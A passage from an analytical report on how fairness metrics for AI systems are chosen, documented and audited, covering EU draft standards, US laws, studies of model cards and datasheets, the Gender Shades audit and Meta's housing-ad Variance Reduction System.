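The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise every metric at once, but it lets the provider decide which to give up and what tolerances to set. A related draft, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying any acceptable levels. According to DIN's abstract, the biases covered by prEN 18283 include those that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final text relies heavily on that specification, a provider that never specified a bias as unwanted may have less to test.

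Making outcome tests optional is probably the draft's biggest weakness. An output test based on spending would have found little wrong with the US hospital algorithm. A careful provider might have questioned the spending label during the mandatory data test, but only if it suspected that spending was a poor measure of illness. In the lender's case, an outcome test could check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other banks.

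### Why the tolerance has to come first

Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 72% in group B, a true gap of 8 percentage points. The lender tests it on 600 creditworthy people from group A and 300 from group B. If the lender had set a tolerance of 5 points before testing, the model would fail about five tests out of six. But if the lender measured a gap of 8 points first, it could then set a tolerance of 10, find a reason for it, and pass the model. It could do the same for any gap, so the test would not rule out any model.

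A tolerance fixed in advance can still be too generous. The lender could choose 15 percentage points, which would let the model refuse 45 more of group B's 300 creditworthy applicants than it would if the rates matched. An inspector who read the bias profile could at least challenge that figure. The lender could also run a private trial before choosing the tolerance. Annex IV requires all test reports, so hiding the trial would break the rules, but an inspector would struggle to discover that the trial had taken place.

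Napolitano adds that the draft requires a provider to show that its system is acceptable, rather than presuming it is until someone proves otherwise. This can matter a lot when the test is small. Suppose the lender measures a gap of 3 points, with a standard error of 2.8 points and a tolerance of 5. If the model were presumed fair, it would pass, because chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points. But the true gap could plausibly be nearly 8 points, so the lender has not shown that it is below 5. To show this with the usual 95% confidence, the lender would need more than five times as many applicants, assuming the larger test also found a gap of 3 points. The draft may apply the principle differently, but any version should give providers a reason to run larger tests.

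### Other standards and frameworks

Three voluntary documents on AI bias are older than the European draft, and none clearly requires a developer to justify its fairness metric.

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard. It sensibly places identifying stakeholders and setting acceptance criteria at the start of a project, before design and testing, as the European draft does. But none of the headings in its main text concerns the choice of a metric. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that it avoids directly addressing what bias is and how developers should treat it. In October 2024, European standards bodies approved the specification for provisional use for an initial three years. They planned to ask members after two years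 whether it should become a European standard.

IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, has developers keep a bias profile throughout a system's life. IEEE's public summary covers selecting validation data and communicating the limits within which a system should be used, but it does not mention explaining the choice of fairness metric.

According to *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for fairness metrics suited to the field, definitions of equity suited to the context, and transparent reporting. A developer who followed this advice would have to consider why a metric suited its use, but would face no penalty for not documenting the reason. The SMART+ framework is more specific, placing the choice of metrics and the documentation of unacceptable levels of bias in the requirements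 stage, before the system is designed.

| Document | Status | Must the developer justify the fairness metric? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Law; most high-risk duties begin in December 2027 | Not clearly; Annex IV covers performance metrics |
| prEN 18283 | Draft standard | Yes, for each risk |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Voluntary specification | Not clearly; it covers acceptance criteria |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Voluntary standard | Not mentioned in its public summary |
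| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | No, but the metric should suit the context |

Some US states have considered making impact assessments compulsory, and Colorado went furthest with a broad law in 2024. As passed, it required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required most deployers to complete an impact assessment every year. The assessment had to include any metrics used to evaluate the system's performance, but the law did not specify a fairness metric. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* notes that the law did not define reasonable care either. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and later amendments may have changed these provisions.

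### Who checks the choice and who can see it

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit and hiring, and the 2026 amendment confirms that only the biometric systems among them can currently require an outside assessor. A lender could therefore choose its metric, set its tolerance, run the test and decide that it had passed, without anyone else looking at the results before launch. A New York employer, by contrast, has to hire an independent auditor.

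Providers can also decide that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it does not pose a significant risk. But they must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasons. This is an improvement on New York, where employers that consider themselves exempt do not have to publish anything.

The bias profile goes only to the authorities, so the people affected cannot see it. Napolitano points out that EU law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, why it chose it, which biases it found or what it considers acceptable. An applicant in group B could receive an explanation of her refusal without learning that the lender accepted a gap of 5 points between the groups.

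When a developer does not publish its reasons for choosing a fairness metric, people outside the company have to look for discrimination themselves. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that, in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The advertisers had not targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that the system was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that it was reaching the people most interested in each job, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The two sides disagree about which differences are legitimate, and a published rationale for the metric would have let people argue about this earlier.

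Credit cases can depend on individuals in the same way. A challenge to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, reached the EU's Court of Justice because someone who had been refused credit took legal action. Most refused applicants probably lack the time or money to sue.

### Whether standards bodies should decide

Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act leaves difficult moral questions to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, can answer the questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among groups with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. They also have to avoid writing rules that are too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. In January 2025 the Commission issued a draft instruction for them to gather expertise in fundamental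 rights. This could improve the advice they receive, but it would not give them a mandate to settle a political disagreement.

The draft on bias partly avoids this objection because it requires a process and leaves the choice of metric to the provider. But a lender has even less claim than a standards committee to decide whether a difference in repayment rates is an injustice that it should correct. The standards bodies have also made some important choices themselves, such as making outcome tests optional, and few of the people affected will ever read the draft.

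The process has also drawn official criticism. The European Ombudsman announced in November that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In October the Commission had proposed wider reforms that would make it easier for small firms to take part, cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The Commission would be more accountable for rules it adopted itself, but it would face the same disagreement about what counts as fair.

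### The case for flexibility and confidentiality

The case for letting developers choose the metric is strong when a law covers as many uses as the AI Act does, because the most harmful kind of error differs from one use to another. New York's law covers only hiring and promotion, yet its single formula already gives misleading results for a plagiarism detector. Davis and Schmidt also see benefits in keeping the law general, because standards bodies can revise technical guidance faster than legislators can amend a law.

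Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment postponed the problem without fixing it. Requiring a specific metric for each use would add to that burden. But explaining the choice of metric in writing takes little extra work once a developer has thought it through, and the amendment already lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form. Testing is the expensive part, and a provider has to do it whether or not it explains its metric.

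There are also good reasons to keep parts of a bias profile confidential. It may describe how a model works or reveal weaknesses that competitors could exploit. Results for very small groups could identify individuals. Providers that expected to publish everything might also look for fewer risks and be less candid about them, since an admitted bias might be used against them in court. New York employers already have this reason to keep poor audit results private.

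These arguments apply much less to the name of the metric, the reasons for choosing it and the tolerance. A competitor would gain little from learning that the lender uses equal opportunity with a limit of 5 points. The lender could publish those items in plain language, as the Alan Turing Institute's Fairness Position Statement requires, and share the detailed test data only with the authorities.

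Equality bodies can seek the rest of the profile on the public's behalf. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documents they need, and that authority must obtain them from the provider if necessary. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) is a handbook for these bodies, 47 of which belong to the European network Equinet. An applicant in group B could complain to an equality body and prompt it to request the lender's bias profile. She would first need some reason to suspect that the model had treated her group unfairly, and a letter refusing her a loan would probably not give her one.

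## Whether developers complete, read and act on documentation

The draft European standard would require a lender to record its fairness metric, its tolerance and its reasons. That record can improve the loan model only if developers fill it in properly, colleagues read it, and someone acts on it. Researchers have studied each step, but mostly for documentation in general and very rarely for the choice of a fairness metric.

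### What developers had published by 2022

The largest counts of documentation come from Hugging Face, which displays a model card for each shared model but in 2022 did not check what developers had written in it. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) collected every card on the site on 4 July 2022 and found non-empty cards for 21,902 of 55,280 models (40%) and 1,925 of 6,758 datasets (28%). *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 (43%). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so popular models usually had one.

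Liang and colleagues measured how often developers had filled in each section of the cards, and found that the sections on subjects that matter for fairness were much less complete.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 27% of the completed evaluation sections gave performance results, or about 4% of all cards. Liang and colleagues classified sentences automatically, so they may have missed some results in tables. Most of the results were for the whole test set. A lender could learn from such a card that a model was 85% accurate, but not whether it wrongly refused more people in one group than in another.

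Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards and found a metrics section in 6.9%. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. In a sample of 321 dataset cards, 9% had anything in the section on considerations for using the data, where creators are supposed to describe known biases.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) applied 22 yes-or-no questions to 132 documents from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub. About 35% discussed bias or ethics in some way, but fewer than 10% backed this up with measurements. Companies, and GitHub users who had chosen to write model cards, covered more than Hugging Face users did. Even so, some of the discussion was thin. One company said it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model, but gave no result that readers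 could check.

None of these three studies reports how many developers explained their choice of fairness metric. Developers who justified a metric would almost certainly also report a measurement, so the share in Bhat and colleagues' sample was probably below 10%.

These figures are out of date. Hugging Face had grown to 350,000 models by the time Lang Oreamuno and colleagues wrote up their results, and NeurIPS has since made some dataset fields compulsory. But developers probably still leave out much of their reasoning. The human-written cards that Toma and colleagues examined in 2026 rarely covered decision thresholds.

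Automation is one way to get a neglected section completed. Liang and colleagues found 639 sections on environmental impact, and model-building software had written 542 of them by adding an estimate of carbon emissions to the card. A platform could add error rates for each group in the same way if developers supplied test data with group labels.

### A trial of better model cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card affects how people use a model. They picked 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. They compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

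Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and got different results. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads. With so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation for the difference.

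Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence about fairness. A detailed card may attract users because it explains how to install the model. A card that disclosed a large gap between groups ought to put some lenders off, so a fall in downloads among them would be a good sign. A more useful trial would test whether people who read the card chose a model that worked well for their own applicants.

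### Why developers leave questions unanswered

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues worked with 14 people from four teams at a large technology company in the summer of 2020 to study how developers fill in datasheets. They interviewed each person, asked them to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had used recently, and interviewed them again. Of the 11 completed datasheets the researchers analysed, only one gave detailed answers throughout.

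Participants were mainly concerned with whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and much less with whether using it could harm anyone. Most had to be prompted before they connected the questions with responsible AI. Five people answered some version of "no" when asked on the form whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. Others found it unreasonable to have to predict future uses.

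People also lacked information and rarely looked for it. Data scientists who received data that others had processed often could not explain how it was collected, while engineers closer to the source could not explain how it was later labelled. Many left a question blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one person asked a colleague to confirm an answer. The lender's data scientists could easily receive a column headed "defaulted" without knowing that staff had given borrowers in group A extra time to pay, and the staff who knew would never see the datasheet.

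Heger and colleagues caution that they did not evaluate datasheets as Gebru and colleagues intended them to be used. They gave participants all the questions at once in a 15-page document, after the data already existed, and left out the guidance on when to answer each question. Ten participants also chose data that their company was continually updating, although the questions were written for fixed datasets. A few participants found the exercise thought-provoking, including one who began to consider how the questions applied to other datasets, but it did not reliably prompt reflection in this group.

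Participants in Heger and colleagues' study had little reason to put more effort into documentation. One said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork". Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard much the same from 24 people at AI companies, large technology firms and consultancies. Documentation did not count towards their performance reviews or promotion, and the person who writes a model card already knows what is in it. One start-up founder called documentation a "luxury". Some companies also worried about revealing how their models worked. All 24 people were already involved in documentation, so developers elsewhere are probably less enthusiastic.

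Teams do document things when not doing so has caused them problems. One team in Heger and colleagues' study kept its own short datasheets because it had once trained a model on useful data and then found that nobody had recorded where the data came from. A badly chosen fairness metric is less likely to lead a team to start documenting, because it harms people outside the company. If the lender's model wrongly refuses creditworthy people in group B, its developers may never hear about it.

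Making the form compulsory would solve only part of the problem. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews research in which developers under time pressure copied text from other systems' documentation, even where it did not fit. A lender that rewards its staff for completed forms may get many records that give the same reason. The lender would do better to have a reviewer send back any reason that could apply equally well to a different model. The reviewer would also need to accept bad news, since Winecoff and Bogen point out that developers may avoid recording harms for fear of legal trouble or bad publicity.

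### Boyd's test of a good datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems in data they have not seen before. Boyd asked 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it to each plan a project for an imaginary jewellery chain. The chain wanted its cameras to detect faces, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

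Every participant received a sample of 171 photographs that Boyd had deliberately skewed. About 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to also receive a datasheet stating that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to have the photographs published.

Participants worked on the problem for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

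| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

64% of people with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. The difference is large, but the groups were small. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22, which means that if datasheets made no difference, more than a fifth of experiments like this one would show a gap at least this big by chance. The result is consistent with datasheets helping a lot or not at all.

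The datasheet seems to have prompted some participants to raise ethical issues. Ten of the 11 read at least some of it, and the one who didn't was the only participant who never mentioned an ethical issue. Seven participants raised an issue unprompted, and four of them first did so while reading the datasheet. Half of the remarks that the datasheet prompted came while people were reading technical passages, such as the one on how the photographs were selected. This suggests that a plain description of the data can draw attention to bias, even without a question about ethics.

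The skewed data was the issue most relevant to fairness metrics, and the gap between the groups was smaller there. Five people with a datasheet and four without one brought up biased training data unprompted. The timing may have helped both groups. Boyd ran the study in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news.

The conditions in Boyd's study also favoured the datasheet. Boyd wrote a thorough one that openly described the skew, whereas most of the people in Heger and colleagues' study gave short answers or none. Boyd's participants had also set aside an hour for a paid session, but three of them complained about the datasheet's length and put it down for a while before returning to it. People who put a datasheet down at work may not return to it. A participant in another study that Winecoff and Bogen cite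 expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching a document. One of Heger and colleagues' participants said most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions.

A meeting may be a decent alternative. Every participant without a datasheet raised at least one ethical issue by the end of Boyd's interview, and most needed only a few questions to do so. Boyd therefore suggests that employers ask engineers about ethical problems, though not on every form, because people might get used to answering "no". For the lender, a colleague who asked "How do we know these people defaulted?" might achieve as much as a written question, if someone recorded the answer.

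### Noticing bias without agreeing on fairness

Boyd also asked participants what they would do about the data. Ten described how they would rebalance the photographs, and together they named five different goals. Three people mentioned two goals each.

| Goal for the training photographs | People who proposed it |
|---|---|
| Match the stores' customers or locations | 4 |
| Include each group equally | 4 |
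| Match the US population | 2 |
| Make the system similarly accurate for each group | 2 |
| Match the criminal population | 1 |

Of these goals, only similar accuracy across groups resembles a fairness metric, because it is about how well the system works for each group. The other goals are about who appears in the photographs, and meeting them does not guarantee similar accuracy. For instance, if the system needs more examples to learn to recognise darker-skinned women, a sample that matches the US population may contain too few of them. Matching the criminal population is riskier, because it could reproduce any bias in policing.

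Some of the proposed methods would have made the data look balanced without solving the problem. Two participants considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people. One planned to automate this, while the other dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ as well as skin tone.

Participants also disagreed about which errors mattered, and the choice of metric often depends on this. One engineer with a datasheet was willing to accept more false alarms because missing a thief would cost the store more. An engineer without one worried that the store might call the police on an innocent shopper, and asked whether saving a $500 ring was worth putting lives at risk. The second engineer has a reason to compare false positive rates between groups, while the first would care more about the share of thieves the system catches. A datasheet describes the photographs, so it could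 not settle this disagreement. The engineers would have needed to know what store staff do after an alert.

The datasheet may have had more influence on whether people wanted to keep the data at all. Four participants considered looking for a different dataset, and all four had the datasheet (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Boyd could have found many other differences between the groups. The participants were also describing what they would do in an exercise, where they didn't have to persuade a client to pay for new photographs.

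### Prompts inside the developer's own software

Bhat and colleagues thought that developers would document models better if prompted while building them. They designed DocML, a tool for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. If a user tries to export a card with empty sections, the tool flags them.

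Sixteen people took part in a test of the tool, and half of them had access to it. Each participant received a notebook with an incomplete model card, chose between two models, then built another one and updated the card. Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. One described the sensitive characteristics that the model used and how it might affect two groups of people. The other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. Such notes are useful for starting to identify groups to compare, but choosing a metric requires much more.

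This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.2). The tool did not help people correct mistakes either. Bhat and colleagues planted three errors in each card, so each group of eight could have fixed 24. The group with the tool fixed nine, and the group without it fixed ten. Prompts to fill in empty sections apparently did not encourage people to check sections that already had text. If the lender's record wrongly described how staff recorded late payments, a similar tool might not lead anyone to correct it.

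Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test such prompts. They had just told all participants about model cards, so even the comparison group received a reminder. The participants also had only about 20 minutes for each task and were new to the tool. A longer trial at a company could show whether people keep reading the prompts or learn to click past them.

### Better data compared with reminders

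Writing about ethics does not necessarily make a model fairer. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) instead measured the algorithms that about 400 machine learning engineers built. About 80% of the engineers were taking a university programming course, and the rest were freelancers. Each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from personal details like those on a job application. The researchers tested the algorithms on 20,000 people whose standard test scores they already knew. They also changed some applicants' gender and nothing else, to see whether the predictions changed.

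They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Training data | Additional help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | None | Used for comparison |
| Representative sample | None | Less biased predictions |
| Unrepresentative sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not because of less bias |
| Unrepresentative sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample | Less bias if engineers understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

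The reminder mainly reduced the variance of predictions, meaning errors in both directions without a pattern. It had less effect on bias, meaning predictions that are consistently too high or too low, for example for women. The reminder seems to have made engineers more careful without leading them to correct the problem it was about.

The guide to correcting the sample was more specific than the reminder but did not reliably improve on it. Most engineers given the guide did not follow its advice, and so ended up with worse algorithms than those given only the reminder. Better data helped most, and about a third of that benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to financial incentives when their data were good.

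None of the groups received a datasheet, so the experiment does not show how well documentation would have worked. A datasheet is more informative than a general reminder because it can show who is missing from the data, but a reader still has to know what to do about it, and the results for the guide suggest that many would not. So documentation may be most useful when it leads someone to get better data, as four of Boyd's participants wanted to do. The lender could warn its developers that it has no outcomes for refused applicants, but it would probably achieve more by paying for records of how those people repaid loans elsewhere.

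A more diverse team may not catch these problems without this help. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased algorithms. However, they found that men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy.

### Four ways documentation might help

Winecoff and Bogen review 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of how people use them, including those by Boyd, Heger, Bhat, Liang and their colleagues. They identify four ways documents might improve decisions and four kinds of obstacle. The obstacles overlap, but each threatens one of the benefits in particular.

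| How documentation might help | What this could mean for the lender | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It informs people who use the data or model later | A colleague building a car-loan model learns that refused applicants have no recorded outcomes | Authors have little time or reward, so they omit details or let them go out of date |
| It helps teams to discuss risks | Compliance staff and data scientists use the same record to debate the tolerance | Readers may not understand the technical terms, or may have no way to reach the authors |
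| It prompts people to think about harm | Someone who has to define "default" decides to check how staff record late payments | People may not recognise the harm, or may lack the power to prevent it |
| It improves development and oversight in general | An auditor can compare the lender's claims with dated test results | Records are separate from the tools and approval steps that staff use every day |

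The evidence for the first benefit is mixed. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a sizeable share misidentified the model's purpose. An applicant or manager with that misunderstanding could hardly judge whether equal opportunity was a suitable metric. Records can also go out of date. The reasons for choosing a metric are likely to go out of date first because a person has to revise them, but a reader would need those reasons to challenge the metric.

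Documentation seems to work better as an aid to discussion than as a substitute for it. Many developers skim a document and then talk to its author. This works when the author is a colleague, but not when a lender has bought its model from another company. A vendor's explanation of its fairness metric therefore has to be complete enough to understand without follow-up questions.

The third benefit depends heavily on who has authority. Winecoff and Bogen cite research inside a company where staff understood that racial identity was complicated but still had to sort people into non-overlapping categories because the business wanted it. Writing about the problem did not give them the power to change it. In a more encouraging study, members of Wikipedia communities discussed their competing values as they documented a model, and they made better-informed decisions about its design. The lender's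 developers would similarly need a say in the metric, or at least a manager who had to respond to their concerns.

The argument that documentation generally improves development and oversight is sensible but largely untested. Winecoff and Bogen say there is little direct evidence linking documentation to better governance. For 26 of the 37 proposed forms, the only evaluation was that someone had filled one in. About half of the 22 studies took place in a laboratory, and most of the research looked at only a single point in time. Winecoff and Bogen selected studies for relevance instead of searching systematically, so they may have missed some, but they are unlikely to have overlooked a large body of evidence on outcomes.

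### Measuring the choice of metric

Almost none of this research measures whether documentation changes which fairness metric a developer chooses. Liang and colleagues counted downloads, Bhat and colleagues looked at what people wrote, and Cowgill and colleagues measured bias without asking engineers to select a metric. Boyd came closest by asking how people would rebalance the photographs, but the question concerned training data, and the answers were not a test of the datasheet.

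Researchers cannot easily judge which fairness metric is the better choice, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a lender should use equal opportunity or demographic parity. They could instead test whether developers avoid metrics that the data cannot support. For example, they could give two groups of developers the same loan records, and give only one group a datasheet explaining that staff had recorded late payments differently for borrowers in groups A and B. Developers who understood the problem would correct the label before calculating equal opportunity, or choose a metric that did not depend on it. The researchers could count how many developers in each group did so.

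Such an experiment would need about 45 developers in each group to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the datasheet as large as the one Boyd observed. If the effect were half as large, a difference of 15 percentage points, the experiment would need about 170 developers in each group.

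## Deployed systems measured before and after intervention

A datasheet may help developers choose a suitable metric, but the people a system classifies benefit only if the finished system treats them differently. Few studies check whether it does. The best evidence comes from an audit of commercial face analysis, a legal settlement over housing advertisements on Facebook, and a welfare model that the city of Amsterdam tested and then abandoned. Written records played some part in each case, but so did outside testers, journalists or the courts.

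### Face analysis after a public audit

IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, sold software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often these products were wrong for each combination of gender and skin tone. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

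*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products on the same photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft, Megvii | Yes | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points | Fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points |
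| Amazon | No | 31.37% | 8.66% |
| Kairos | No | 22.50% | 6.60% |

No company's error rate started above 34.7%, so the one that improved by 30.4 points finished at 4.3% or lower. Raji and Buolamwini report that all three also narrowed the gaps between men and women and between darker- and lighter-skinned people. In the Amazon and Kairos products, the error rate for darker-skinned women was more than three times the overall rate, which is why a buyer needs disaggregated results.

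The first audit did not measure Amazon or Kairos, and Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was later found to be close to the worst result in that audit. This is fairly good evidence that the audit mattered, because technical progress across the industry should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. But both may have been improving from an even worse start that nobody had measured. The companies named in the first audit also knew which benchmark the auditors used and could have tuned their products to it.

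The case is weaker evidence about documentation. Developers are meant to report the same kind of disaggregated results in a model card, but here outsiders measured them and published them with the companies' names. A company might react differently to a card that its own staff had written and few people had read. To separate these influences, researchers could test many vendors' products and randomly assign the vendors to four groups. They would send one group its results privately, publish the results of another, ask a third to write model cards, and leave the last alone. They would then retest every product on new photographs.

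Comparing error rates suits a product that only guesses gender, because any wrong guess is a failure of service. The comparison doesn't settle whether software should guess gender at all. Amazon had also sold its face analysis system to law enforcement agencies, but the metric is poorly suited to policing. Police searching for a suspect want to know how often the software matches the wrong person, and a product could guess everyone's gender correctly while confusing two women with each other.

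Some companies eventually did more than fix their error rates. IBM pledged to halt development of facial recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon paused deployment, according to Science Borealis, a Canadian science blogging network. Withdrawing a product protects people from all its errors while the withdrawal lasts. But by then the companies had other reasons to reconsider, including the 2020 protests over race and policing, so their decisions can be credited only partly to the audit.

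### A legal target for housing advertisements

Facebook decides who sees an ad partly by predicting who will respond to it, so a housing ad aimed at everyone in a city can still reach mostly one racial group. In June 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the Fair Housing Act, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing but, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

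The settlement's fairness metric compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen ads on Meta's platforms, weighted by how many they saw. The actual audience consists of those who were shown this ad, weighted by the number of impressions, or times it appeared to them. The difference between the two is the ad's variance:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

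If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. This measure is related to demographic parity because it ignores who would have clicked on the ad or rented the flat.

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) gives Meta's account of the system. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the two audiences, then keeps measuring and correcting while the ad runs. It corrects by raising or lowering the amount Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf for a chance to show the ad to a particular user. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

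The settlement required only a set percentage of housing ads to stay within a variance of 10%, and a lower percentage to stay within 5%. These targets rose during 2023. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviews Meta's compliance, lists them with Meta's first results in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). It published later results under the same title, including reports in March and October 2024. The table covers ads with at least 300 impressions, and each cell gives the target followed by the result.

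| Measure | January–April 2023 | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 80.6%; 87.6% | 90.2%; 93.8% | 90.2%; 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 68.5%; 78.1% | 78.3%; 83.8% | 78.3%; 86.3% |
| Race, within 10% | 69.7%; 75.6% | 80.1%; 81.3% | 80.1%; 83.8% |
| Race, within 5% | 48.5%; 52.1% | 56.8%; 58.8% | 56.8%; 64.0% |

The settlement set targets, unlike New York's Local Law 144. Meta met all of them in these periods, including slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, but 36% of housing ads in the last period still exceeded the 5% limit for race.

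The reports can't show the size of the system's effect, because the first one covers the months after launch and there is no matching figure from before. Some of the later improvement could also come from counting longer-running ads, which give the system more time to make corrections. In 2023 Meta counted only ads that started and finished within the same four-month period, but for 2024 it planned to include any ad that finished in the period.

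### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's. The check confirmed Meta's arithmetic but could not have revealed errors in the totals.

Guidehouse found weaknesses by testing the calculation on invented users. One concerned the estimate of race. Meta assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. When Guidehouse used this cut-off without the random noise that Meta adds for privacy, 96.0% of the invented ads were within the 10% limit. With a cut-off of 60%, only 59.5% were. Guidehouse describes 50% to 60% as a range that balances accuracy against the number of people left unclassified, so two reasonable choices gave very different results. The real ads might be less sensitive to the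 cut-off, but a target of 80.1% means little unless the cut-off is also fixed.

Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, had no access to records of individual users, but its questions also led Meta to discover a fault in how the company sampled the eligible audience. In late 2023, about one sample in ten contained fewer than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated that the fault was too small to change whether Meta had met its targets.

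### An independent test of Meta's system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, made the missing comparison by buying ads themselves. They ran each ad twice, once with the housing label, which switches the system on, and once without it. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records and balanced by race and sex.

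Half of the 36 pairs tested for variance by race. Without the system, this variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

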